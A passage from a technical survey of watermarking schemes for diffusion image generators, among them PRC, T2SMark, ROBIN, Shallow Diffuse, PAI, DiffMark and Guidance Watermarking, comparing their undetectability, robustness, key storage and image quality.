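A provider that wants the lossless guarantee has to know which nonce belongs to a picture it finds online. In ordinary encrypted communication, the sender attaches the unencrypted nonce to the message. A picture has no reliable place for the nonce, because metadata is easily lost and the recovered noise contains errors. To survive those errors, the nonce would have to be repeated many times within the noise, and anyone who inverted the picture could see the repetition. Encrypting the nonce doesn't help,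 since the detector would need another nonce to decrypt it.

Thietke and colleagues conclude that the provider must store every nonce it has ever used and try each of them on every picture it checks. For ten billion pictures, the nonces would take up only 120 gigabytes, at 12 bytes each, but each check would require generating about 20 terabytes of keystream. The extra comparisons also require a stricter threshold. To keep the overall false-positive rate at one in a million over ten billion nonces, with one registered message for each, about 193 of the 256 bits would have to match. This still allows about 63 wrong bits, so computation is the larger obstacle.

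### Pseudorandom codes

The provider needs a string that a key holder can recognise despite errors, but that looks random to everyone else. Pseudorandom codes, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024), produce such strings. An ordinary error-correcting code adds structure that anyone can see, such as repeated bits, whereas the structure in a pseudorandom code can be found only with the key. Christ and Gunn proposed replacing the randomness in any generative model with codewords from such a code.

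Gunn, Zhao and Song applied the idea to diffusion models in a scheme known as PRC. The key contains a secret list of parity checks. Each check names t of the 16,384 positions in the noise and requires an even number of ones among the bits there. To mark a picture, the provider does the following:

1. Draw a new random string of bits that satisfies all the checks.
2. Flip a small share of the bits at random (just under 2% when t = 3), and combine the result with a fixed secret string that hides it further.
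3. Write the bits as signs c_i, each +1 or −1, draw ordinary Gaussian noise y, and set each entry to z_i = c_i |y_i|.
4. Generate the picture from z.

The detector inverts the picture, removes the secret string and examines the checks. Each check holds with probability one half in an unmarked picture, and more of them hold in a marked one unless inversion has lost too many signs. The full detector gives more weight to large recovered values because their signs are more reliable. The provider draws a new codeword for each picture under the same key, so it has no nonces to store or try.

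Under the undetectability theorem, an efficient attacker gains only a negligible advantage over guessing, even if they can request as many pictures as they like and choose each request based on earlier answers. The theorem depends on the code being pseudorandom. According to *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026), that pseudorandomness rests on the assumed difficulty of learning parity with noise, which means solving a system of equations in ones and zeros when some of the answers are wrong. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) notes that undetectability in this sense is the same as secrecy in steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking material.

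PRC also has a proven limit on false positives. The provider chooses a rate F, and for any picture made independently of the key, the chance that a randomly drawn key flags it is at most F. Unlike the p-value in Tree-Ring, this limit requires no assumption about the noise recovered from unmarked pictures. However, the guarantee is an average over possible keys, so a particular key could have a somewhat higher false positive rate.

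The tests support the claim about quality. On the same prompts, FID was 63.5 without a watermark, 63.7 with PRC and 69.9 with Gaussian Shading using one key. Gunn and colleagues also trained a classifier on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures. It learned to recognise every watermark they tried except PRC, where it memorised the training pictures but scored 50% on new ones.

### What PRC gives up

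The number t sets a trade-off between secrecy and robustness. If each sign comes back right with probability p, independently, a check on t positions holds with probability

(1 + (2p − 1)^t) / 2,

leaving aside the deliberate flips. The table applies this to the sign accuracies that Chen and colleagues measured for plain inversion.

| Positions per check | Checks that hold, unedited pictures (p = 0.856) | Checks that hold, edited pictures (p = 0.662) |
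|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68.0% | 51.7% |
| 7 | 54.6% | 50.02% |

The key contains roughly 16,000 checks, so the share of checks that hold in an unmarked picture varies by about 0.4 percentage points around 50%. With t = 3, the excess over 50% in edited pictures is about four times that variation and usually detectable. With t = 7, the mark is still clear in unedited pictures but is gone from edited ones.

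Short checks are easier for an attacker to find. Gunn and colleagues describe a brute-force search that takes about n^(t−1) steps, where n is the number of entries in the noise. That is about 270 million steps for t = 3, which an ordinary computer can easily run, and about 2^84 for t = 7. They recommend t = 7 for cryptographic undetectability, but used t = 3 in most of their robustness tests. They say undetectability "is not guaranteed against motivated adversaries" at the settings they tested, and warn against using the scheme for steganography.

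PRC's theorem and its robustness results therefore apply to different settings. At t = 3 the mark is hard to notice, and a standard classifier fails to learn it, but a determined attacker could expose it. This is enough for a provider that mainly wants to preserve picture quality, but not for one that needs to keep the mark's presence secret.

Reading a message is also harder than detecting one. Gunn and colleagues recovered 512-bit messages with slightly less robustness than plain detection, and up to 2,500 bits from unedited pictures. Their decoder looks for a message consistent with all the checks. Too many errors generally make it lose the whole message, whereas Gaussian Shading's vote loses a few bits.

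This may explain why published accuracies for PRC differ so much, even on unedited pictures. With 256-bit messages and 50 inversion steps, Zhang and colleagues recovered every message exactly. With ten inversion steps, the T2SMark paper reports a bit accuracy of 0.649 and Qian and colleagues report 0.909. If a failed message gives random bits, these figures mean about 30% and 82% of the messages were recovered exactly. Both ten-step tests still detected the mark in every unedited picture. The number of steps can't be the only cause, because these two tests used the same number and got different accuracies.

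### Gaussian Shading++: a seed inside the picture

*Gaussian Shading++* combines the two approaches. The provider draws a random 32-bit seed for each picture and writes it into two of the latent's four layers with a pseudorandom code. The other two layers carry a 256-bit message as in Gaussian Shading, with 32 copies of each bit. The seed and a permanent secret key determine the keystream that encrypts this message. The detector reads the seed, rebuilds the keystream and decrypts the message. It adds up the evidence from all copies of each bit, giving more weight to large recovered values, whereas Gaussian Shading counts every copy equally.

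The provider keeps one permanent key and never has to search through nonces. However, the seed adds a new point of failure, because a single wrong bit in it produces the wrong keystream and scrambles the whole message. Bit accuracy was 1.000 on 500 unedited pictures, but the seed is the weak part once pictures are edited.

The paper proves that the watermark is undetectable when one key is used for many pictures. The proof replaces the hash function's output, the pseudorandom codeword and the keystream with truly random bits, one after another, and argues that nobody could notice any replacement. It needs the same kind of assumption as PRC, including checks that lengthen as the noise array grows, and it treats the hash function as perfectly random.

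Proofs of this kind describe what happens as keys and seeds get longer, and a 32-bit seed is short. After about 77,000 pictures, it is more likely than not that two share a seed. If both belong to the same user, nearly all of their noise values have the same signs, because the message halves match exactly and the seed halves differ only where the code has flipped a small share of the bits at random. Such pairs are too rare to reduce variety much, but an attacker who collects many pictures could look for them, and a provider with ten billion pictures would certainly produce some.

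The paper argues that PRC is theoretically weaker because part of what it encodes stays the same whenever the message does. At t = 3, however, PRC's formula gives 39 fresh random bits per picture, more than the 32 in the seed. The paper also reports that PRC's noise only narrowly passed two normality tests, with p-values of 0.07. This is slight evidence of a flaw, because a perfectly normal sample would produce a p-value that low 7% of the time and the two tests measure nearly the same thing.

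### T2SMark: messages in the large values

T2SMark also stores a random number in the picture, but protects it by writing bits only into noise entries more than 0.674 from zero, about half of the total. Inversion is least likely to flip the signs of these large values. The provider draws the other entries at random from the middle of the distribution, and they carry no information.

One of the four layers holds a 16-bit session key, written under a permanent master key. The session key determines how the other three layers hold the message. A 256-bit message gets 24 large entries for each bit, compared with 64 entries of any size in Gaussian Shading. For each bit, the detector uses the key to adjust the signs of the recovered values, adds them up, and reads the bit from the sign of the total. On unedited pictures, the bit accuracy was 1.0000 with only ten inversion steps. Variety was 0.7069,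 almost the same as the 0.7072 for unmarked pictures.

The first layer doesn't stay Gaussian across pictures, because the master key makes the same entries large in every picture. Under the truncated normal distribution, the average square is about 1.86 for these entries and about 0.14 for the rest, compared with 1 everywhere for ordinary noise. Someone who inverted many pictures and averaged the squares at each position could expose this pattern.

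The paper acknowledges a detectable anomaly of this kind. On 1,000 test pictures, its classifier detected T2SMark with 57.8% accuracy and PRC with 53.2%, where guessing would give 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the figures were 51.8% and 51.6% respectively, both consistent with guessing. T2SMark is therefore hard to detect from single pictures, but it lacks PRC's theoretical guarantee.

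A 16-bit session key has 65,536 possible values, so after about 300 pictures, a user is more likely than not to have two with the same key. The designers still consider 16 bits sufficient because a single user is unlikely to generate enough pictures to exhaust the values. Longer keys reduce repeats but are harder to recover, and an error in the session key spoils the message. In the paper's tests, a 32-bit key lowered the average bit accuracy on edited pictures from 0.975 to 0.948.

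### Gaussian Shannon: every bit correct

Zhang and colleagues designed Gaussian Shannon for messages that must be recovered exactly. An image might carry its licence terms, its creator and a date for someone to read offline. That reader has no list of known messages to search for the closest match, and one wrong bit could change the terms.

Gaussian Shannon first encodes the 256-bit message with a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, which adds 768 check bits. It then repeats the resulting 1,024 bits 16 times, scrambles them with a key and uses them as the signs of the noise. PRC also uses parity checks, but keeps them secret to hide the mark, whereas Gaussian Shannon uses them only to correct errors and hides the mark by scrambling the bits.

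The detector tries to correct each of the 16 copies separately. If a corrected copy satisfies every parity check, the detector accepts its message. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote across the copies to reduce the errors to a level the code can handle, then tries to correct the result. If that also fails, it uses the recovered bits only for approximate matching.

On unedited pictures, Gaussian Shannon and PRC recovered all 256 bits every time, and Gaussian Shading did so 98.9% of the time. Gaussian Shannon's advantage appears mainly after edits, when it recovered 96.5% of messages exactly, compared with 38% for Gaussian Shading. The paper describes scrambling with a key but no way to get a new keystream for each picture. A provider that reuses the key and message would have the same loss of variety as with Gaussian Shading, and one that changes the key each time would have to store every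 key.

### ShapeMark: a message in the order of the noise

ShapeMark hides the message in the arrangement of the noise values. The provider uses a key to draw an ordinary Gaussian array and then proceeds as follows:

1. Rank the 16,384 entries by size, ignoring signs, and divide them into four bins of 4,096.
2. Use the key to divide each bin into 64 blocks of 64 entries.
3. Form 64 groups, each with one block from every bin.
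4. Rearrange the four blocks in each group according to the message. Four blocks have 24 possible orders, of which the scheme uses 16, so each group carries four bits and the picture carries 256.
5. Shuffle all 256 blocks with a key derived from a new nonce.

The detector inverts the picture, undoes the shuffle, regenerates the original array from the key and finds the order that fits each group best. An edit may change many individual values without making a block of large values look like a block of small ones. On unedited pictures the bit accuracy was 1.0000. Qian and colleagues also tested messages of up to 2,048 bits, with lower accuracy after edits.

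Rearranging the entries does not change their values, and the noise for any single picture is still Gaussian. But the detector has to redraw the same array from the key, so all pictures made with one key start from the same 16,384 values in different orders. Independent noises would not share values. The paper measures variety and quality but does not prove that the watermark is undetectable.

Its variety score was 0.734, higher than the 0.709 for unmarked pictures. Qian and colleagues present this as the best result, but a watermark that left the distribution unchanged should match the unmarked score. PRC scored 0.726 in the same test, so some of the difference may come from the measurement.

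ShapeMark's detector also has to get each picture's nonce from a log or a provenance record. If a picture arrives without a record of its nonce, the provider must try the stored nonces one by one, as with Gaussian Shading.

### The schemes compared

The table leaves out the register that links messages to users, which every scheme needs for attribution. Bit accuracies and the shares of messages recovered in full are for unedited pictures carrying 256-bit messages.

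| Scheme | Payload | Undetectable without the key? | Key storage | Accuracy on unedited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Shading, new nonce each time | 256 bits | Yes, if the cipher is secure | One key and a nonce for every picture | Bit accuracy 0.9999; 98.9% of messages whole |
| Gaussian Shading, one nonce | 256 bits | No; a classifier is right 99% of the time | One key and one nonce | Bit accuracy 1.000 |
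| PRC | 512 bits, or 2,500 if nobody edits the picture | In theory, with long checks; not guaranteed at t = 3 | One key | All messages whole with 50 inversion steps; bit accuracy 0.65 and 0.91 with ten |
| Gaussian Shading++ | 256 bits | In theory, with long checks; the 32-bit seed eventually repeats | One permanent set of keys | Bit accuracy 1.000 |
| T2SMark | 256 bits | No, but hard to detect from single pictures | One master key | Bit accuracy 1.0000 |
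| Gaussian Shannon | 256 bits | Only with a new keystream each time | One key, or one for every picture to stay undetectable | All messages whole |
| ShapeMark | 256 bits | No proof | One key and a nonce for every picture | Bit accuracy 1.0000 |

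## Marks written during the denoising steps

Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading and PRC all control the starting noise. A provider can instead let the sampler run for a while and write the mark into a later latent, or alter the sampling steps themselves. Five schemes do this according to a plan fixed before sampling begins. (Guidance Watermarking and CLaW also intervene during sampling, but they check the mark as they go.)

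### What a provider gains by waiting

The sampler settles a picture's layout early, so a mark written later leaves the composition mostly intact. To measure this, researchers generate each picture twice from the same starting noise, once with the mark and once without, and compute the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / e),

where e is the root-mean-square difference between the two pictures' pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 255. Tree-Ring typically scores about 15 decibels, which means a difference of 45 and in effect another picture. At 24 decibels the difference is 16, and at 35 it is 4.5.

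A high PSNR matters mainly to users who want to keep a particular picture, such as an artist who has spent hours adjusting a prompt. Marks written late in denoising also leave the starting noise random, so a provider can reuse one key without making the layouts of its images more alike.

Detection also takes less work, because the detector only has to run the sampler back to the step where the provider added the mark. The provider can't add it too late, because the remaining steps have to blend the mark into the picture.

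A scheme can also alter the early steps to tie the mark more closely to the picture's content, so that an attacker has more trouble separating the two.

### ROBIN: a strong mark and a prompt that hides it

*ROBIN* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2024) inserts the mark once, after 70% to 80% of the sampling. Stable Diffusion's noise schedule runs from timestep 1,000 (pure noise) to 0, so the insertion falls between timesteps 300 and 200. A 50-step sampler visits every twentieth timestep, so it has 15 to 10 steps left at that point.

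They chose this window by disturbing the latent's frequencies at different timesteps and measuring the effect on the predicted noise. The disturbance mainly affected the guidance term, which carries the prompt, before timestep 200, and the prediction made without the prompt after it. Inserting the mark earlier changed the picture's content more, and inserting it later could leave the mark visible.

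The mark consists of rings in the latent's Fourier transform, as in Tree-Ring, but it covers 70% of the frequencies. To hide such a large mark, the sampler receives a second prompt for the remaining steps. This hiding signal, h, is not made of words. It is an array of numbers in the format in which the network receives prompts. With C for the user's prompt, the noise prediction becomes

ε = a ε(x, C) + b ε(x, h) + (1 − a − b) ε(x, ∅),

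where a and b set the strength of the two prompts.

Huang and colleagues learn the ring values k and the hiding signal h together, using two losses:

- **Image loss:** the mean squared difference between the unmarked picture and the clean estimate that the network makes from the marked latent with the help of h.
- **Guidance loss:** the mean squared difference between ε(x, h) and ε(x, ∅) at the marked latent. It keeps the hiding signal weak, because strong guidance makes inversion less accurate.

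The hiding signal minimises the sum of the two. The rings minimise the same sum minus 0.005 ‖k‖, a term that rewards a stronger mark. Training starts from random rings and an empty prompt, and repeats three steps for 1,000 rounds:

1. Pick one of 50 generated pictures and add noise up to a random timestep between 200 and 300.
2. Hold h fixed and adjust the mark, then average the values within each ring so that the pattern still looks the same after rotation.
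3. Hold the rings fixed and adjust h.

The resulting pair works for any picture, but each new key needs its own training. ROBIN therefore suits providers that want a single zero-bit mark for a whole model better than those that want a key for each user.

The detector inverts the picture to the insertion step with an empty prompt and computes the average distance to the rings. This took 0.53 seconds, compared with 2.60 for Tree-Ring. Supplying the hiding signal during inversion made recovery worse. Huang and colleagues did not expect this and do not explain it.

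On Stable Diffusion 2, the AUC for unedited pictures was 1.000 and the PSNR was 24.0, compared with 15.4 for Tree-Ring. Inserting random rings late, with no hiding signal, accounted for about half of that gain, bringing the PSNR to 20.1. Adding a learned hiding signal raised it to 21.7, and learning the rings as well raised it to 24.0. The FID rose from 25.5 without a mark to 26.9, slightly more than with Tree-Ring.

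The paper also reports that ROBIN follows prompts better than Tree-Ring, with a CLIP score of 0.396 against 0.364, compared with 0.403 for unmarked pictures. This comparison is doubtful because the figures for the two schemes probably come from different test conditions. The Tree-Ring CLIP score and FID match those Wen and colleagues published, and unmarked pictures scored only 0.363 in their tests.

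### Shallow Diffuse: directions that barely affect the image

In *Shallow Diffuse*, Li, Zhang and Qu (2026) insert rings at timestep 300 without any training. They argue that most small changes to a latent at that stage barely affect the final image the model predicts.

Write f(x) for the clean estimate that the network makes from latent x. Add a mark of strength λ in a direction u of length 1. If f is close to linear around x, then

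f(x + λu) ≈ f(x) + λ J u.

J is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each entry of the clean estimate responds to each entry of the latent. Its rank r is the number of independent directions in the latent that affect the estimate. In earlier measurements on several models, the numerical rank was less than 1% of d, the number of entries, between timesteps 200 and 700.

A random direction has, on average, only a share r/d of its squared length in the directions that matter. With r/d = 0.01, and if J does not stretch its input, the clean estimate moves by no more than about sqrt(0.01) = 0.1 times λ on average. The DDIM step carries the mark along in its other half:

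marked x_{t−1} ≈ unmarked x_{t−1} + sqrt((1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) / (1 − ᾱ_t)) λu.

The picture's content thus stays nearly the same while the mark remains in the latent, where inversion can recover it.

The argument is approximate in several places. The proofs assume that f is exactly linear, whereas real networks are only roughly so. The guarantee is also much weaker than the average. With high probability, the clean estimate moves by at most λL times

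sqrt(r/d + sqrt(18π³ ln(2r) / (d − 2))),

where L is the most that J can stretch any direction. For Stable Diffusion's 16,384 entries and a rank of 1%, this factor is about 0.67, so the theorem allows a far larger change than the expected 0.1.

A bigger gap is that the proofs cover only one step at a time. If the mark never affected the clean estimate at any step, the square-root factor would shrink the mark to nothing by the end, because ᾱ reaches 1 and the finished latent is a clean estimate. Some of the mark must therefore enter the estimate along the way, probably in the last steps, where the rank rises again until nearly every direction affects it.

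The proofs also assume a random direction, but the actual mark is a ring pattern in chosen frequencies. In a test on 100 pictures, the same pattern gave a PSNR of 29.1 in the low frequencies and 38.0 in the high ones, with equally good detection. Rank alone can't explain that difference or the best timestep. The rank is lowest between 500 and 700, but the scheme worked best between 200 and 300. Li and colleagues suggest that inversion errors outweigh the lower rank at earlier stages, or that rank behaves differently in latent models, since the rank measurements came from a model that works on pixels.

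The scheme overwrites a disc of radius 8 around the highest frequencies of one latent layer. The sampler then finishes with an empty prompt, which the detector also uses, so guidance causes no mismatch over the steps the detector has to invert. The detector computes Tree-Ring's score η at timestep 300. Li and colleagues call η a p-value, but their formula gives a score, so a provider still has to set a threshold using unmarked pictures.

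On 5,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Shallow Diffuse had a PSNR of 35.5, an unchanged CLIP score and an FID of 25.60, compared with 25.56 without a mark. The true-positive rate on unedited pictures was 1.00 at a false-positive rate of 1%. ROBIN's PSNR was 24.6 in the same paper's test. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to ROBIN's use of low frequencies, which is consistent with their frequency test. However, Shallow Diffuse withstands rotation and cropping much less well.

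The scheme can also mark an existing picture. The provider inverts the picture to timestep 300, inserts the rings and runs the sampler forwards again. For COCO photographs, this gave a PSNR of 32.1, compared with 32.3 for inverting and rebuilding them without a mark, so nearly all of the change came from inverting and rebuilding.

Li and colleagues say that their choice of timestep carries over to FLUX, where they calculate that the equivalent is about 20% of the way from picture to noise. Their results give little support for this, because the insertion point hardly seems to matter on FLUX. When they moved it from 10% to 90% in a test on 100 pictures, the PSNR stayed between 31.3 and 31.7 and the true-positive rate between 0.81 and 0.87.

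### PT-Mark: pulling the picture back

PT-Mark writes an ordinary Tree-Ring key into the starting noise, then corrects every later step so that the result resembles the unmarked picture. Wang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *PT-Mark*, describe the following procedure:

1. Invert an unmarked picture and save the latent at each step. Call these latents z*_t.
2. Write the key into the recovered starting noise, sample from it and save these latents as well. Call them ẑ_t.
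3. Start again from the marked noise. Before each step, tune the numbers that represent the empty prompt, for 10 iterations.

Guidance uses the empty-prompt prediction, so changing these numbers changes the direction of the step. With z for the latent that the step would produce, the tuning minimises

1.5 ‖z − z*_{t−1}‖² + 0.0007 ‖M (z − ẑ_{t−1})‖₁.

The first term pulls the latent towards the unmarked trajectory. The second, a sum of absolute differences, keeps the latent close to the marked trajectory inside M, the regions where a segmentation network finds the mark. Although the second term has a small weight, removing it lowered the average AUC on edited pictures from 0.99 to 0.87 and raised the PSNR only from 28.2 to 28.3.

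The method uses Tree-Ring's detector, with a full inversion, and neither the detector nor the diffusion model needs training. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the AUC for unedited pictures was 1.00. The PSNR was 28.2 on one set of prompts and 27.4 on another, compared with 15.2 and 12.7 for Tree-Ring and 23.6 and 22.3 for ROBIN. The paper's FID of 11.3 measures the distance from the unmarked pictures, so it isn't comparable with the usual FID against real photographs.

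The tuning is slow. Generating a marked picture took 150 seconds, compared with about 12 for Tree-Ring. ROBIN needed 1,370 seconds of training and then under four seconds per picture, so Wang and colleagues' claim that their scheme is more efficient than ROBIN holds only if the provider generates fewer than ten pictures with the same key.

### PAI: a user's key in the noise and the early steps

PAI, from *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection*, ties the mark to the picture's content by using a private key twice, in the starting noise and in the first five of 50 denoising steps. It does not try to preserve the layout the picture would have without the mark.

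The key K is an array of Gaussian numbers with the same shape as the latent. For each picture, the provider also draws an array S of numbers between 0 and 1, using the time of generation as the random seed, and stores the timestamp in the picture's metadata. The Box–Muller transform, a standard way to turn uniform random numbers into Gaussian ones, combines the two entry by entry:

x_T = sqrt(−2 ln S) cos(2π Φ(K)).

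Φ(K) is the probability that a normal draw falls below K, so applying Φ turns the key's entries into uniform numbers. Suppose an entry of K is 0.5 and the matching entry of S is 0.3. Then Φ(K) is 0.69, the cosine is −0.36, the square root is 1.55 and the noise value is −0.56.

If the key is random, the noise for any single picture is exactly Gaussian. But the square root is never negative, so the key alone determines every sign, and all of a user's pictures start from noise with the same signs in all 16,384 positions. The correlation between two such noises is π/4, or about 0.79, which is higher than the 0.64 for Gaussian Shading with a repeated nonce. By this calculation, the timestamp adds rather little variety, although the paper presents it as a source of variety, and a user who repeats a prompt will probably get similar layouts.

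In the first five steps, the sampler multiplies each entry of the clean estimate by a factor that depends on the key:

x_{t−1} = sqrt(ᾱ_{t−1}) (1 + 0.1 K) x̂_0 + sqrt(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) ε_θ(x_t).

For the entry above, the factor is 1.05. Most factors lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and the later steps build the picture from these slightly altered estimates.

To check a claim of ownership, the detector inverts the picture, dividing by the same factors, and computes the mean squared difference from the noise that the key and timestamp should give. It accepts the key if this difference is below 1.761. The difference averages 2 for unrelated noises, before any inversion error, but is only about 0.43 for two noises with the same key and different timestamps. This probably explains why verification still succeeded every time in the paper's tests with altered timestamps.

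PAI's inversion depends on the key, so the method suits a user who presents a key better than a provider who wants to trace an unknown picture. At best, the provider could run the first 45 inverse steps once for all users, but it would have to repeat the last five for each user.

PAI needs no training. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it detected the mark in all 5,000 marked pictures and in none of 5,000 unmarked ones. Its FID was 29.3, compared with 28.4 for Tree-Ring and 29.5 for Gaussian Shading. The paper reports no PSNR for unedited pictures, but it gives a CLIP similarity of 0.84 between the marked and unmarked versions. Tree-Ring scored 0.86, so PAI changes the picture about as much as an ordinary starting-noise watermark.

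It is hard to tell what the steering adds, because the paper compares 5, 10 and 15 altered steps but not zero. Detection on unedited pictures was perfect in all three cases. Raising the strength from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the true-positive rate to 25.6%.

The paper also claims to prove that a wrong key always gives a larger difference than the right one, however close the two keys are. The proof assumes that the starting noises from the two keys are independent, which can't be true when the keys are nearly equal. In the paper's test, keys with small random changes passed up to 15% of the time. The error matters little in practice, because two independently drawn keys will almost never be that close.

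### DiffMark: a learned signal added at every step

DiffMark is the only one of the five schemes that avoids inversion. Nguyen-Le, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Multi-Bit Watermarking Across Frozen Diffusion Models via Latent Consistency Bridges*, train an encoder network to turn a 64-bit message into an array δ the size of the latent. The sampler adds δ to the latent before every step:

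x_t → x_t + δ.

The effect builds up until the finished latent carries the message. To read it, the detector encodes the picture into a latent and runs a small decoder network once. This took 16 milliseconds, compared with 240 for Shallow Diffuse and 755 for Tree-Ring.

Training the encoder through all 50 sampling steps would take too much memory, so Nguyen-Le and colleagues train it through a latent consistency model, a version of the diffusion model trained to reach a similar result in four steps. The decoder also trains on latents from the full 50-step sampler, since it will have to read those. Training the encoder and decoder leaves the diffusion model unchanged.

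Penalties for visible changes push δ towards zero, but accurate decoding requires a large δ. The two networks therefore learn to transmit messages first, for up to 50,000 steps without the diffusion model and then with it. The penalties begin only after that, including one that moves δ into the high frequencies. Training with 128-bit messages failed because the encoder could not keep the signals for different messages apart.

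On unedited pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the bit accuracy was about 0.94 and the true-positive rate was 1.00 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That accuracy means about four wrong bits per message. If errors are independent, only about 2% of messages are recovered without errors, so the provider needs to compare each recovered message with a register of messages.

In a test with 100 million registered messages, the nearest message was the correct one for 99.9% of 1,000 marked pictures. The test had no threshold for rejecting unmarked pictures. By the coin-toss formula used for Stable Signature, an overall false-positive rate of one in a million with a million users would require at least 59 of the 64 bits to match. At the reported bit accuracy, roughly a fifth of marked, unedited pictures would then match no user.

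The same encoder and decoder worked without further training on four other models in the Stable Diffusion family, with bit accuracies from 0.933 to 0.955. Within that family, DiffMark largely avoids two problems Google raised with such marks, that they are slow to detect and tied to one model. Models with a different latent, such as FLUX, would need new training, which Nguyen-Le and colleagues leave for future work.

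It is unclear how much DiffMark changes a picture. The paper reports a PSNR of about 11 for DiffMark, Tree-Ring, Shallow Diffuse and StegaStamp. StegaStamp marks finished pictures and scored 26.7 in Li and colleagues' test, so the paper's main comparison probably did not pair each marked picture with its own unmarked version. DiffMark's FID on COCO prompts was 67.9, slightly better than Tree-Ring's 70.2, but the paper gives no FID for unmarked pictures.

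### The schemes compared

The image-quality figures come from different prompts and test sizes, so only large differences between rows mean much. PSNR compares marked with unmarked pictures.

| Scheme | Where it writes | Training | Detector | Image quality | Accuracy on unedited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBIN | Once, with 15 to 10 of 50 steps left | 1,000 rounds for each key | Inversion to the insertion step, then distance to the rings | PSNR 24.0; FID 26.9 (25.5 unmarked) | AUC 1.000 |
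| Shallow Diffuse | Once, with 15 of 50 steps left | None | Inversion to the insertion step, then Tree-Ring's score | PSNR 35.5; FID 25.60 (25.56 unmarked) | True-positive rate 1.00 at 1% false positives |
| PT-Mark | Starting noise, with a correction at every step | None, but 150 seconds per picture | Full inversion, then Tree-Ring's test | PSNR 27.4 to 28.2 | AUC 1.00 |
| PAI | Starting noise and the first 5 of 50 steps | None | Full inversion with the user's key | FID 29.3 (28.4 for Tree-Ring); no PSNR | True-positive rate 100%, with no false positives in 5,000 |
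| DiffMark | Every step | Encoder and decoder, once for a family of models | One pass of a small network | FID 67.9 (70.2 for Tree-Ring); PSNR unreliable | Bit accuracy 0.94 for 64 bits; true-positive rate 1.00 at 0.1% false positives |

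## Self-reflective schemes that check their own output

ROBIN, DiffMark and the other schemes that write the watermark during denoising follow a fixed plan, so they cannot adjust when it comes out weak in a particular picture. Self-reflective schemes read their own output, or run the sampler backwards on it, and then correct the latent. They do this while generating a picture, marking an existing one, or checking a suspicious one.

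### Where the term comes from

Bai, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Zigzag Diffusion Sampling*, coined the term "diffusion self-reflection" for alternating denoising with inversion. They took the idea from language models, which can improve an answer by reviewing it. Their method, Z-Sampling, aims at better pictures and involves no watermark. Each zigzag has three moves:

1. Denoise the latent x_t by one step with strong guidance.
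2. Invert the result by one step with weak guidance, which gives a new latent x̃_t at the original noise level.
3. Denoise x̃_t with strong guidance and continue from there.

With equal guidance in both directions, the first two moves would nearly cancel. The useful effect comes from the difference, which Bai and colleagues call the guidance gap. Write w₁ for the strong guidance and w₂ for the weak. Leaving aside the approximation error of inversion, the DDIM step and its inverse give

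x̃_t = x_t + (φ_t/γ_t) (w₁ − w₂) [ε(x_t, C) − ε(x_t, ∅)].

Each zigzag therefore pushes the latent towards the prompt in proportion to the gap. In the earlier single-entry example, φ_t/γ_t is about −0.2 and the predictions with and without the prompt differ by 0.02, so a gap of 5.5, the default for Stable Diffusion 2.1, moves the entry from 1.00 to about 0.98. With the DreamShaper model, an automatic judge trained on human preferences favoured the Z-Sampling picture up to 94% of the time.

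The same guidance mismatch degrades noise recovery when a detector lacks the prompt. A provider that combined Z-Sampling with a starting-noise watermark could expect nearly twice the usual guidance error, because each zigzag has already displaced the latent before the detector adds its own error. Bai and colleagues did not test this.

"Self-reflective" is also a fair description of several watermarks built on a similar loop, although their designers do not use the word.

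### Steering each step with a detector

Guidance Watermarking takes an existing detector for finished pictures and steers the sampler towards pictures in which that detector finds the mark. Gesny and colleagues tried it with the 48-bit detector from Stable Signature and the 256-bit detector from VideoSeal, another watermark for finished pictures. Neither the detector nor the diffusion model needs retraining. At each guided step, the program does the following:

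1. Run the remaining denoising steps to get a finished picture.
2. Apply the detector, which returns one number for each message bit.
3. Compute the loss L = 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between these numbers and the intended message, written as +1s and −1s.
4. Work out how L changes with each entry of the latent (the gradient, ∇), and adjust the predicted noise so that the next step lowers the loss.

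The adjusted prediction is

ε̂ = ε + ω sqrt(1 − ᾱ_t) ∇ log L,

where ω sets the strength. (The paper has a minus sign here. With a positive ω that would raise the loss, so the sign is probably a slip.)

The program can also edit the finished picture before reading its watermark, which steers the sampler towards watermarks that survive the edit. It computes a gradient for each kind of edit and combines the gradients with a method that reduces conflicts between them. Stable Signature's detector normally fails on pictures that have been rotated by 90 degrees or median-filtered, but including these edits in the loop greatly improved detection.

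If a sampler with T steps finishes the picture at every step, it runs T(T + 1)/2 denoising steps in total, or 325 for T = 25. Gesny and colleagues reduce this computation by guiding only the last steps. They also compute the gradient at the finished latent and apply it directly to the current one, which avoids backpropagating through the denoising steps.

The table gives their results for the model Sana, averaged over unedited and edited pictures. Capacity is the estimated number of bits that a provider could transmit reliably. The last column gives the false-positive rate at which the detector still finds 90% of the marks. These rates come from a formula because such errors are too rare to count in a test.

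| Guided steps | Total denoising steps | Capacity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 325 | 207.5 bits | 10⁻⁹⁶ |
| Last 15 | 130 | 178.0 bits | 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| Last 10 | 70 | 117.7 bits | 10⁻³⁷ |
| Last 5 | 35 | 15.3 bits | 10⁻⁶ |
| None; VideoSeal marks the finished picture | 25 | 178.7 bits | 10⁻⁴⁷ |

Guiding the last 15 steps embeds a message about as long as ordinary VideoSeal's and makes the watermark easier to detect, but it requires about five times as many denoising steps. With fewer guided steps, a provider would do better to watermark the finished picture.

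The guided pictures keep their composition but differ slightly in tone, colour and shape. With the VideoSeal detector, the PSNR between marked and unmarked versions was 18.5 on Stable Diffusion 2, 23.5 on Sana and 26.0 on FLUX. The FID barely changed on Sana and FLUX, but on Stable Diffusion 2 it unexpectedly improved from 5.0 to 2.2.

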